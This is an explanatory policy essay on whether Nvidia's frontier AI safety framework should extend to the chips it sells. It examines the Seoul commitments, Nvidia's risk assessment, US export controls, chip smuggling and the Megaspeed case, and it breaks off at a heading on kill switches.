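# Whether a Chipmaker's Safety Commitments Should Cover the Compute It Sells

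## What does Nvidia's safety framework cover, and where do its chips fit?

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the chips on which AI companies train and run their models. It also builds AI models, mainly the Nemotron family, and has published a safety framework for them, which is a policy for finding and limiting the severe risks that a very capable model could bring. Several leading AI developers have such a policy, but unlike most of them, Nvidia builds models only as a sideline. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its data centre business, which mostly sells AI chips and the equipment that links them, brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue, or about 93%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

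The framework places conditions on Nvidia's models but not on its chips. It does not apply when a laboratory buys or rents Nvidia's hardware to train a model, even one far more capable than anything Nvidia has built. That might be a gap, or a sensible division of labour between a toolmaker and its users. To judge which, one has to know how the chips reach the companies that train frontier models (general-purpose models at or beyond the capability of the best existing ones), and exactly what Nvidia has promised.

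### From chip design to training run

An accelerator is a chip built to do a huge number of simple calculations at once. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units) because it first designed them to draw images for video games, which requires the same kind of repetitive arithmetic.

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training feeds the model text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per active parameter per token (a word or a piece of one). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's technical report on its best model as of June 2026, gives the model's size as 55 billion active parameters and says its main training phase used 20 trillion tokens. Multiplying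 six by 55 billion by 20 trillion gives about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, would need centuries to do that much work, so developers spread it over thousands of chips for weeks or months.

Those accelerators have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and a slow connection leaves all of them idle. So Nvidia often sells something closer to a machine than to a chip. According to its annual report, its 2024 Blackwell design joins 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in one liquid-cooled unit.

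Nvidia designs the chips, and contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, make them. Server makers build the chips into computers. Cloud companies install the computers in data centres and rent out the computing power, or compute, to AI laboratories, which use it to train models. Some deals skip a step. Nvidia counts distributors, server makers, cloud companies and AI model makers among its direct customers, and classes customers further down the chain as indirect.

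A good deal of Nvidia's revenue comes from companies headquartered in Taiwan, many of which assemble servers for other companies. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data centre revenue from those Taiwan-headquartered companies in fiscal 2026 was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. So Nvidia has some information about customers beyond the first buyer, at least enough to estimate their region, but the estimate doesn't show what they do with the machines.

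Nvidia accounted for about 65.5% of the AI computing power shipped by five large chipmakers in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. This share is measured in H100-equivalents, because chips differ too much in power for a simple count to be meaningful. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, converts chips to this unit by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the figure for an H100, according to its *AI Chip Sales*. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents that quarter, compared with 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, also puts Nvidia's share above 60%.

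The 65.5% figure is from a year ago, and the data support little more precision than "roughly two thirds." Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, though it has the most confidence in the Nvidia ones, and the total leaves out smaller makers. In China, Nvidia's share fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026).

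In May 2026, Nvidia quoted Jensen Huang, its founder and then its chief executive, as saying that its platform "powers every frontier and open source model". That overstates Nvidia's role in training, where it is the largest supplier of chips for frontier models but not the only one. Google has trained its Gemini models on its own TPU accelerators, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic among the outside customers for TPUs in 2026.

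A few customers account for much of Nvidia's revenue. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of it in fiscal 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Epoch AI, relying on Nvidia's own disclosures, reports that the company's top four or five customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue. Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

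But sales outside that group are growing faster. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's November filing, divides the quarter's data centre revenue into $60.1 billion from the giant cloud and internet companies and $47.5 billion from everyone else, almost three times the figure a year earlier. The $47.5 billion includes sales to neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. Two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, are among the clouds that have received Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin.

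Few organisations do frontier training either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* tracks five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Google and Meta own vast numbers of chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, so Nvidia's contract is often with the company renting out the chips rather than the one training the model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when makers had sold about 20 million. Most accelerators are therefore not used for those three companies' work, and a rule that treated every chip sale as a step towards a frontier model would mostly affect the wrong customers.

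### What the Seoul signatories promised

Nvidia's framework originated in the AI summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed there to a set of voluntary promises, which the UK government published on 21 May in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, as well as Samsung Electronics, a hardware maker.

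Signatories to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full, agree to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. They also agree to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how they will stay within them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They further agree to assign responsibility inside the company and tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

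Each of these duties applies to something the signatory itself makes or releases. The companies promise to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly", and a closing paragraph adds that references to models or systems "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only". The words "chip", "hardware" and "compute" do not appear. "Systems" can hardly include a rack of accelerators, because the text defines frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that can handle many different kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A rack with no model on it can't handle any of those tasks.

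One phrase does extend beyond the company's own operations. Risk assessments should consider a model's "foreseeable use and misuse", which includes what other people do with it after release. The signatories thus accepted some responsibility for the downstream use of their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out compute on an enormous scale, made the same commitment.

Nvidia was not among the first companies to sign the Seoul commitments. It joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, along with the American start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, described Nvidia as "principally a hardware developer". The commitments are about models, and nobody revised them to suit a chipmaker when Nvidia joined.

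### Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment

METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, already included Nvidia's framework in a list of twelve company frameworks in March 2025. The current version, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), has "Applicable from August 2025" on its cover.

Nvidia's framework defines a frontier model more narrowly than the Seoul commitments do. The Seoul definition covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, while Nvidia's covers only a model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". A company that catches up with the leaders without passing them therefore has no frontier model under Nvidia's definition. Taken literally, Nvidia's wording excludes every existing model, because none can exceed the most advanced of them.

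Simkin and colleagues then state that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA". By their own definition, this was very probably true. It is slightly at odds with Nvidia's later advertising, which introduced Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026 as a "frontier smart model". But "frontier" seems to be a marketing word there, since the technical report claims accuracy on a par with other open models, such as GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, and doesn't claim to surpass the best closed ones.

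The framework also covers less capable models, assigning each one a risk level from MR1 to MR5. Assessors score the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three scores sets the level.

| Level | Examples of what puts a product there | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail or entertainment; object detection | Engineers record test results |
| MR2 | Finance or education; text generation | Engineers record test results |
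| MR3 | Health care or transport; molecule discovery | Engineers also record safeguards and review them periodically |
| MR4 | Defence; autonomous agents under human oversight | Detailed assessment, with approval from the head of the business unit |
| MR5 | Open-ended capabilities; agents that act without approval | Detailed assessment, with approval from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee |

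In the detailed assessment, engineers score each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its ratings for likelihood, severity and observability, each from 1 to 4. Severity is the sum of ratings for how long the harm lasts and how suddenly it sets in. Observability is the sum of ratings for how hard the hazard is to detect and how unpredictable it is. For frontier models, the listed hazards are cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination.

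The same arithmetic could be used to score the sale of ten thousand accelerators, but Nvidia applies it to a list of products that leaves chips out. Simkin and colleagues name four main types of "AI-based products": model files that customers download; containers, which bundle a model with the software it needs to run; web-based services that let users send questions to a model on Nvidia's machines; and AI systems embedded in something larger, such as a robot or a car. The document sets no conditions on selling chips. Simkin and colleagues do mention GPUs, but as an aid to safety work, saying that fast hardware makes large-scale testing of models feasible.

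Two details of the framework bear on chip sales. Simkin and colleagues list know-your-customer screening, a check of who a customer is, "for users with high output needs" as one way to control access to a model. A heavy user of an Nvidia model may therefore have to identify themselves, but the framework doesn't require the same of someone who orders a warehouse of GPUs, though export law may. This shouldn't be given too much weight, because the framework lets engineering teams choose their safeguards and the screening is only an option. Still, Nvidia has accepted the principle that a very large customer warrants a closer look. It has also accepted contract terms as a safety tool, since the framework mentions licences that forbid certain uses of its models.

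The framework also passes over training compute as a measure of risk. Some regulators sort models by the FLOP used to train them, but Simkin and colleagues consider their own criteria "a more effective proxy for risk than relying on compute thresholds". That view is reasonable for a company judging its own model, because a modest model in a hospital can do more harm than a big one that recommends films. But the criteria are close to useless for a company selling chips. Nvidia cannot see what a customer's unfinished model will be capable of or how autonomous it will be. It can see how many accelerators the customer bought, so compute is the one measure a hardware supplier is well placed to apply.

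Even as a policy for models, Nvidia's framework is thinner than most of its peers. Of the twelve company frameworks covered in the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine contain capability thresholds and nine contain conditions for halting a deployment. Nvidia's contains neither, although the Seoul signatories promised both. It is one of the eight with conditions for halting development. METR also observes that Nvidia focuses more on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophe. Anyone who wants to extend these commitments to chips would therefore be starting from a rather weak policy.

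### Has a newer framework replaced it?

Nvidia seems not to have published a later version of its Risk Assessment as of December 2026. METR's December 2025 list still has the Risk Assessment as Nvidia's entry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and Nvidia is not one of them.

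The law most likely to have required Nvidia to publish a safety framework is California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, which obliges a "large frontier developer" to publish one and comply with it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the two main tests are revenue above $500 million in the previous year and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Nvidia's revenue is more than four hundred times the threshold, but Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training phase used 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifteenth of the compute threshold. Later fine-tuning would have had to use about fourteen times as much compute as that phase to close the gap. The models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) are smaller still, and learned by imitating larger Nemotron models over 1 trillion tokens. Unless Nvidia has privately trained a much larger model, the law does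 not require it to publish a framework.

Nvidia has published at least one document because of European law, a summary of the data used to train a small Nemotron model. It names a representative in Germany but contains no safety policy. Europe's AI Act also has a lower compute threshold than California's law, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training phase used about two thirds of that, so a somewhat larger successor could bring new duties.

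A larger Nemotron would not bring Nvidia's chips under California's law, though. The law requires developers to publish a framework for their own frontier models. In the text CounselStack reproduces, to "deploy" means to make a frontier model available to a third party, which does not include selling the hardware that trained it. The voluntary Seoul commitments have the same scope. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation uses the voluntary frameworks as a source and point of reference. Lawmakers may therefore leave out the same things the voluntary texts do.

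### What a commitment on chips could mean

Should a company that sells compute for frontier training commit to conditions on those sales in its published safety framework? Such conditions might concern where the chips go, who uses them, or what those users train on them. People often conflate these three kinds of conditions, though they are easy to separate.

Tracking where the chips go means knowing which countries and buildings they are in and who owns them. Nvidia might promise, for example, to check that accelerators sold to a data centre in one country have not moved to another. Tracking who uses them means knowing the tenants, because a chip can stay for years in the building Nvidia sent it to while a neocloud rents it to a company Nvidia has never heard of. Tracking what the users train means knowing how large the model is, what dangers it might bring, and whether its developer has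 any safeguards. Even a respected laboratory renting chips in the right building may be training a model it cannot control.

Each promise also calls for different knowledge. Nvidia knows its direct customers and can find out something about where its chips are, while the cloud company knows who rents them. Usually only the laboratory knows what it is training, though the cloud company may be able to guess from the size and length of the job. One could consistently hold that Nvidia should be responsible for which country its chips end up in but have no say over what OpenAI trains on them.

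## Why has Nvidia opposed limits on chip exports?

US export controls, which are government rules on which goods may go to which countries, users and uses, already apply to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia says it obeys them, but it has campaigned against several of the most important ones. Its reasons matter for voluntary commitments too, because promising not to sell to a customer costs a company about as much as being legally barred from doing so. Nvidia's record under the controls is also some of the best evidence of how much a chip seller knows about its customers.

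### Four years of changing limits

ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) recounts that the Biden administration began requiring licences in 2022 to send certain advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the rule that October. It covered only chips that exceeded both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

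A year later BIS dropped the test of connection speed, which brought both chips under the export limits. Nvidia then designed the H20. It does only about 15% as much arithmetic per second as an H100 but reads its memory slightly faster, so it is much better at running a finished model than at training a new one.

In January 2025, in its last full week, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip export licensing to most of the world. Eighteen close allies would face few restrictions, China and Russia would get almost nothing, and most other countries would have a cap on the compute they could import. Tom's Hardware notes that the rule also covered certain AI model weights, the parameters of a trained model. It applied to unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and so came closer than any other American export rule to regulating frontier training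 itself. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

The new administration sometimes tightened controls. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 to China would require a licence, which effectively banned those sales, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The administration reversed its decision in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip and few sales followed.

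In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. The H200 does more than six times as much arithmetic per second as the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule that let officials review H200 licence applications case by case, subject to security and supply requirements.

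*NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms* (Tahir, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report from 10 February 2026 that Nvidia had been resisting licensing terms that included know-your-customer checks. According to the same summary, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Nvidia had to comply.

In December, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave an interview to congressional investigators. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority, reports that Teter received draft H200 conditions from the head of BIS in early 2026 and shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. The companies sent edits, which Teter combined into a single position and presented on a call with several US agencies, at the BIS head's request.

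This could be innocent, since sellers often have to ask buyers whether proposed terms are workable, but these terms existed to guard against misuse by those same buyers. Nvidia's own safety framework also lists know-your-customer screening as a way to control heavy users of its models.

Sales seem to have gone ahead in some form. According to a caption in Fortune (2026) that May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was starting H200 production for customers in China. By November the Commerce Department was working on rules to stop Chinese customers from remotely using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

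### Nvidia's argument for selling

Huang summarized Nvidia's argument against export limits for the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

Nvidia argues that export limits strengthen Huawei, its Chinese competitor. AI engineers write software for a particular family of chips, and moving it to another family takes a lot of work. As long as Chinese engineers work on Nvidia's chips, their tools and models run best on Nvidia's chips everywhere. If the United States forces them onto Huawei's chips, they will improve Huawei's software instead. A ban also gives Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and their money pays for better chips that Huawei can later sell in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Africa. On this view, China gets its AI anyway,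 and the United States loses revenue, influence and perhaps its technical lead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that the controls had failed and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

Nvidia applied similar reasoning to the diffusion rule. On the day the rule appeared, Ned Finkle, the company's vice president for government affairs, called it "misguided" and argued that it would restrict technology already found in gaming PCs while doing nothing for American security. Most of the countries the rule capped, including India and Poland, were not adversaries, and a friendly government that can't get enough American chips has good reason to look for another supplier.

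Nvidia next opposed the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia said the act addressed a problem that did not exist, because it never deprives American customers to serve foreign ones. It also likened the act to the diffusion rule, which it said rested on "doomer science fiction". Congress left the act out of the final defence bill that December.

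That phrase is Nvidia's bluntest statement of its view that the fears behind export limits are exaggerated, and the weakest part of its case. Officials have mostly justified the limits by citing weapons, intelligence and surveillance, which are concerns even if no AI ever escapes human control. Nvidia has a more serious argument about military use. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators the company had argued that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. It would be prudent for that military to avoid depending on an adversary's chips, but it could still use them, for instance to train a model that would later run on Chinese hardware.

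Nvidia has money at stake. Sales to China brought in about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, about 13% of its revenue. That financial interest is a good reason to check Nvidia's argument, but not to reject it.

### The argument for limits

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been the AI company most willing to contradict Nvidia in public. In *Securing America's Compute Advantage* (2025), it urged the government to keep the diffusion rule, tighten parts of it and spend more on enforcement. It argued that access to compute largely determines who can build the most capable models, and that the United States would be foolish to sell its lead in compute. It also described smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, accounts that Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales". Anthropic, too, has a commercial interest in the export limits, because Chinese laboratories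 with fewer chips are weaker competitors.

Members of both parties in Congress oppose Nvidia's position. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened the December hearing by listing three ways around the controls: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access. He said Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their models, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. Two pending bills to tighten controls on chip exports, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have support from both parties.

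Policy researchers have disputed the economic reasoning. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia in the total computing power it could produce. If so, Huawei's sales are limited by its supply of chips rather than by demand, and an H200 sold in China would add to Chinese compute instead of replacing a Huawei chip.

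The dispute is mainly about whether Nvidia's chips displace Huawei's in China or add to everything Huawei can make. Selling them slows a rival down in the first case, but in the second it gives China more compute and has little effect on Huawei.

### What the evidence supports

Chinese output supports the critics' case, at least for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped less than a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025. Even if the true figure were twice that, Huawei would have shipped less than a tenth as much. Other American controls restrict the manufacturing equipment and high-speed memory that Huawei needs to make chips. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

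Nvidia can cite its share of the Chinese market, which had dropped to 34% by the first half of 2026. The drop shows Chinese buyers moving to domestic chips, as Huang predicted. But domestic suppliers can gain share simply because a foreign supplier has stopped delivering, and Beijing was also pushing buyers toward domestic chips. Nvidia also argues, as does Tom's Hardware, that aggressive controls push Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. This long-run argument is harder to dismiss because a guaranteed home market is worth a lot to Huawei over ten years, though nobody can yet measure that effect.

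Chinese laboratories still seem to want Nvidia's chips, especially for training. DeepSeek, the best known of them, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the slowed-down chips that Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. The run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half as much as the main training phase of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

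This evidence is more than a year old, and Huawei has surely improved since. But Alibaba and ByteDance, which know Huawei's products well, were negotiating over the H200 in early 2026, and they would have been unlikely to do so if Huawei's chips were just as good.

The scale of smuggling is hard to measure because successful smuggling goes unreported. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, counted only the cases it could document, finding 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy a few hundred chips. C4ADS says this almost certainly understates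 the total, because it analyzed six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named.

Criminal cases suggest smuggling on a much larger scale than the C4ADS count. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) reported that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. In November 2026, a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

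If Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate is about right, smuggling is tiny compared with Nvidia's total sales but large compared with Huawei's output. Tom's Hardware puts illicit imports at only a fraction of China's total compute, which is consistent with that estimate because China also bought a great many H800s and H20s legally. Smuggling therefore doesn't prove the controls useless, but it does mean their effect depends a good deal on how well sellers and governments check where the chips go.

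Nvidia's reply to the GAIN AI Act has also become less convincing. ABC News describes shortages of manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and memory in 2026, and when those are scarce, a chip built for one customer can mean a longer wait for another. Huang told the Senate that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, which is close to the purpose of the bill his company fought. He could consistently argue that Nvidia already gives America this priority and doesn't need a law requiring it, but then it would be natural for Nvidia to promise it in writing.

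### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

The most detailed evidence on how well Nvidia checks its customers concerns Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore. It came out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Tom's Hardware's account of a New York Times investigation. Nvidia gave Megaspeed partner status within four days of its founding in 2023, according to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today (2026), and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, more than half of them Blackwells, according to customs data in Thairath Online.

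Nothing in that list is illegal. American rules at the time let a company like Megaspeed rent chips to Chinese customers as long as the chips stayed outside China, so the legal question was whether they did. Nvidia regarded such rentals as good for American leadership.

Nvidia had reasons to check where its chips were going. According to Fortune (2025), The Information reported in December 2024 that Nvidia had asked two server makers, Super Micro and Dell, to audit customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that they still had their servers. The Commerce Department had opened an investigation of Megaspeed that year. In May 2025, according to the joint statement, the department's investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site with Singaporean police.

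Huang explained the June decision by saying that Nvidia had gone to inspect the chips, many of which sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them. He said Nvidia eventually suspected that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). If his account is accurate, the check worked, since Nvidia asked to see the chips, met resistance and stopped selling to Megaspeed.

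Teter, however, told House investigators that he ordered the block in October 2025, four months later than the date Nvidia and the government give. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) relays Bloomberg's finding, from Malaysian trade records, that at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, reached Megaspeed in November 2025. Nvidia says the Commerce Department let it send Megaspeed parts and replacements after the ban, but 17,544 chips seems too many for that purpose. A likelier explanation is that Nvidia never told its server makers about the block, which Teter indicated in his interview may have been the case. Those companies sell most of the finished machines, so a "no sell" list they haven't seen would prevent few sales.

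The inventory checks look weak too. In November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had found everything where it should be. Bloomberg later found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of chips sold through partners that was 50,000 short. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found missing equipment there, but didn't say how much. Teter told the House committee that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling.

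Indonesian police, acting on an FBI request, searched a Megaspeed subsidiary early in 2026 and found server racks but no GPUs, according to an unnamed official quoted in Soeriaatmadja (2026), *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*. The official alleged that much of Megaspeed's hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today, two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. In early December the United States put Megaspeed's Malaysian unit on its trade blacklist, and the unit's landlord cut ties with it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

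Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). As of 5 December 2026, no court had found that Megaspeed diverted anything. The evidence against Nvidia therefore points more to carelessness than to complicity. Nvidia approved a new company with Chinese origins in four days, sold it billions of dollars of equipment through intermediaries, and then could not produce an accurate count.

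### What Huang told the Senate

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that the systems were too heavy to smuggle easily. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records the same month, possibly after his remark. In December 2025, when The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia called the idea "far-fetched".

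Nvidia has argued that export limits cost it sales and help its Chinese competitors. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge the following month, mostly for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure, saying they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He has also argued that the United States benefits when developers around the world build on American technology.

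On 1 December, Jensen Huang told House investigators that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. He would not say whether he stood by his 2025 statement, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), another summary by the majority. He also could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed. Two days later, he told the Senate more plainly, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the smuggling occurred far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer".

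In his written statement, he says he believes that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a buyer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". That could be true whether Nvidia checked every buyer carefully or never checked at all, so it means little unless we know how hard Nvidia tried to find out. At least one senator saw this problem. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told Nvidia.

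When Warren pressed him on his earlier denials, Huang answered, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. He may have believed that, but his claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" covered the whole market, and he made it at least five months after Nvidia had reportedly asked Dell and Super Micro to look for missing servers. The kindest interpretation is that Huang meant there was no proof of diversion, and his audience thought he meant there was no diversion.

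He also told the Senate that no company can stop smuggling alone, which is surely right. He described new measures: a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence, a board committee on export controls, and Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that can help locate chips. Nvidia took these steps under political pressure, and they show that it could have done more earlier.

### Rival states and risky models

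Export limits are mainly meant to deny chips to a rival state, while safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent severe harm from frontier models. A chipmaker could serve one aim while neglecting the other, though people on both sides of the Nvidia dispute tend to conflate them.

They do overlap, because a government or seller that knows where the large clusters are and who rents them has information that would help with either. Denial could also help safety by gaining time. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that keeping chips from autocracies would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. That could work only if the leading companies do slow down, and export law does not require them to. A wider lead over China also would not end the race among American developers.

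In other cases, serving one aim does nothing for the other. No export limit applies to an American laboratory that trains a dangerous model in Texas on chips it bought legally. A smuggler who takes eight GPUs to Shenzhen, where a hospital uses them to read scans, has broken the law without making frontier training any riskier. The clearest example is the GAIN AI Act, which would have moved chips from Chinese buyers to American ones, giving American laboratories more compute for frontier training without setting any conditions on how they used it. The diffusion rule came closer to serving both aims, since it was meant to keep the weights of the most heavily trained models out of the wrong hands. But that part of the rule guarded against theft and transfer, and a laboratory could have obeyed it while training something unsafe.

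The aims can even conflict. A licensed sale can carry conditions, such as inspections and checks on who uses the chips, which smuggling avoids. Someone who cared mainly about safe training might therefore prefer to sell some chips openly to Chinese laboratories and monitor them, rather than drive the same laboratories to intermediaries like Megaspeed. This may be the best safety argument for Nvidia's position on exports. But to make it credibly, Nvidia would have to welcome know-your-customer conditions, and Reuters reported that it resisted them.

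## Why did Nvidia reject kill switches in its chips?

Export licensing can block a sale but has no effect on a chip that has already reached the wrong country, so some American lawmakers and researchers want a control inside the chip itself. The most drastic version is a kill switch, which lets someone other than the owner disable the chip remotely. Nvidia rejected the idea on 5 August 2025 in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote the post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

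### Proposals in Washington, a summons in Beijing

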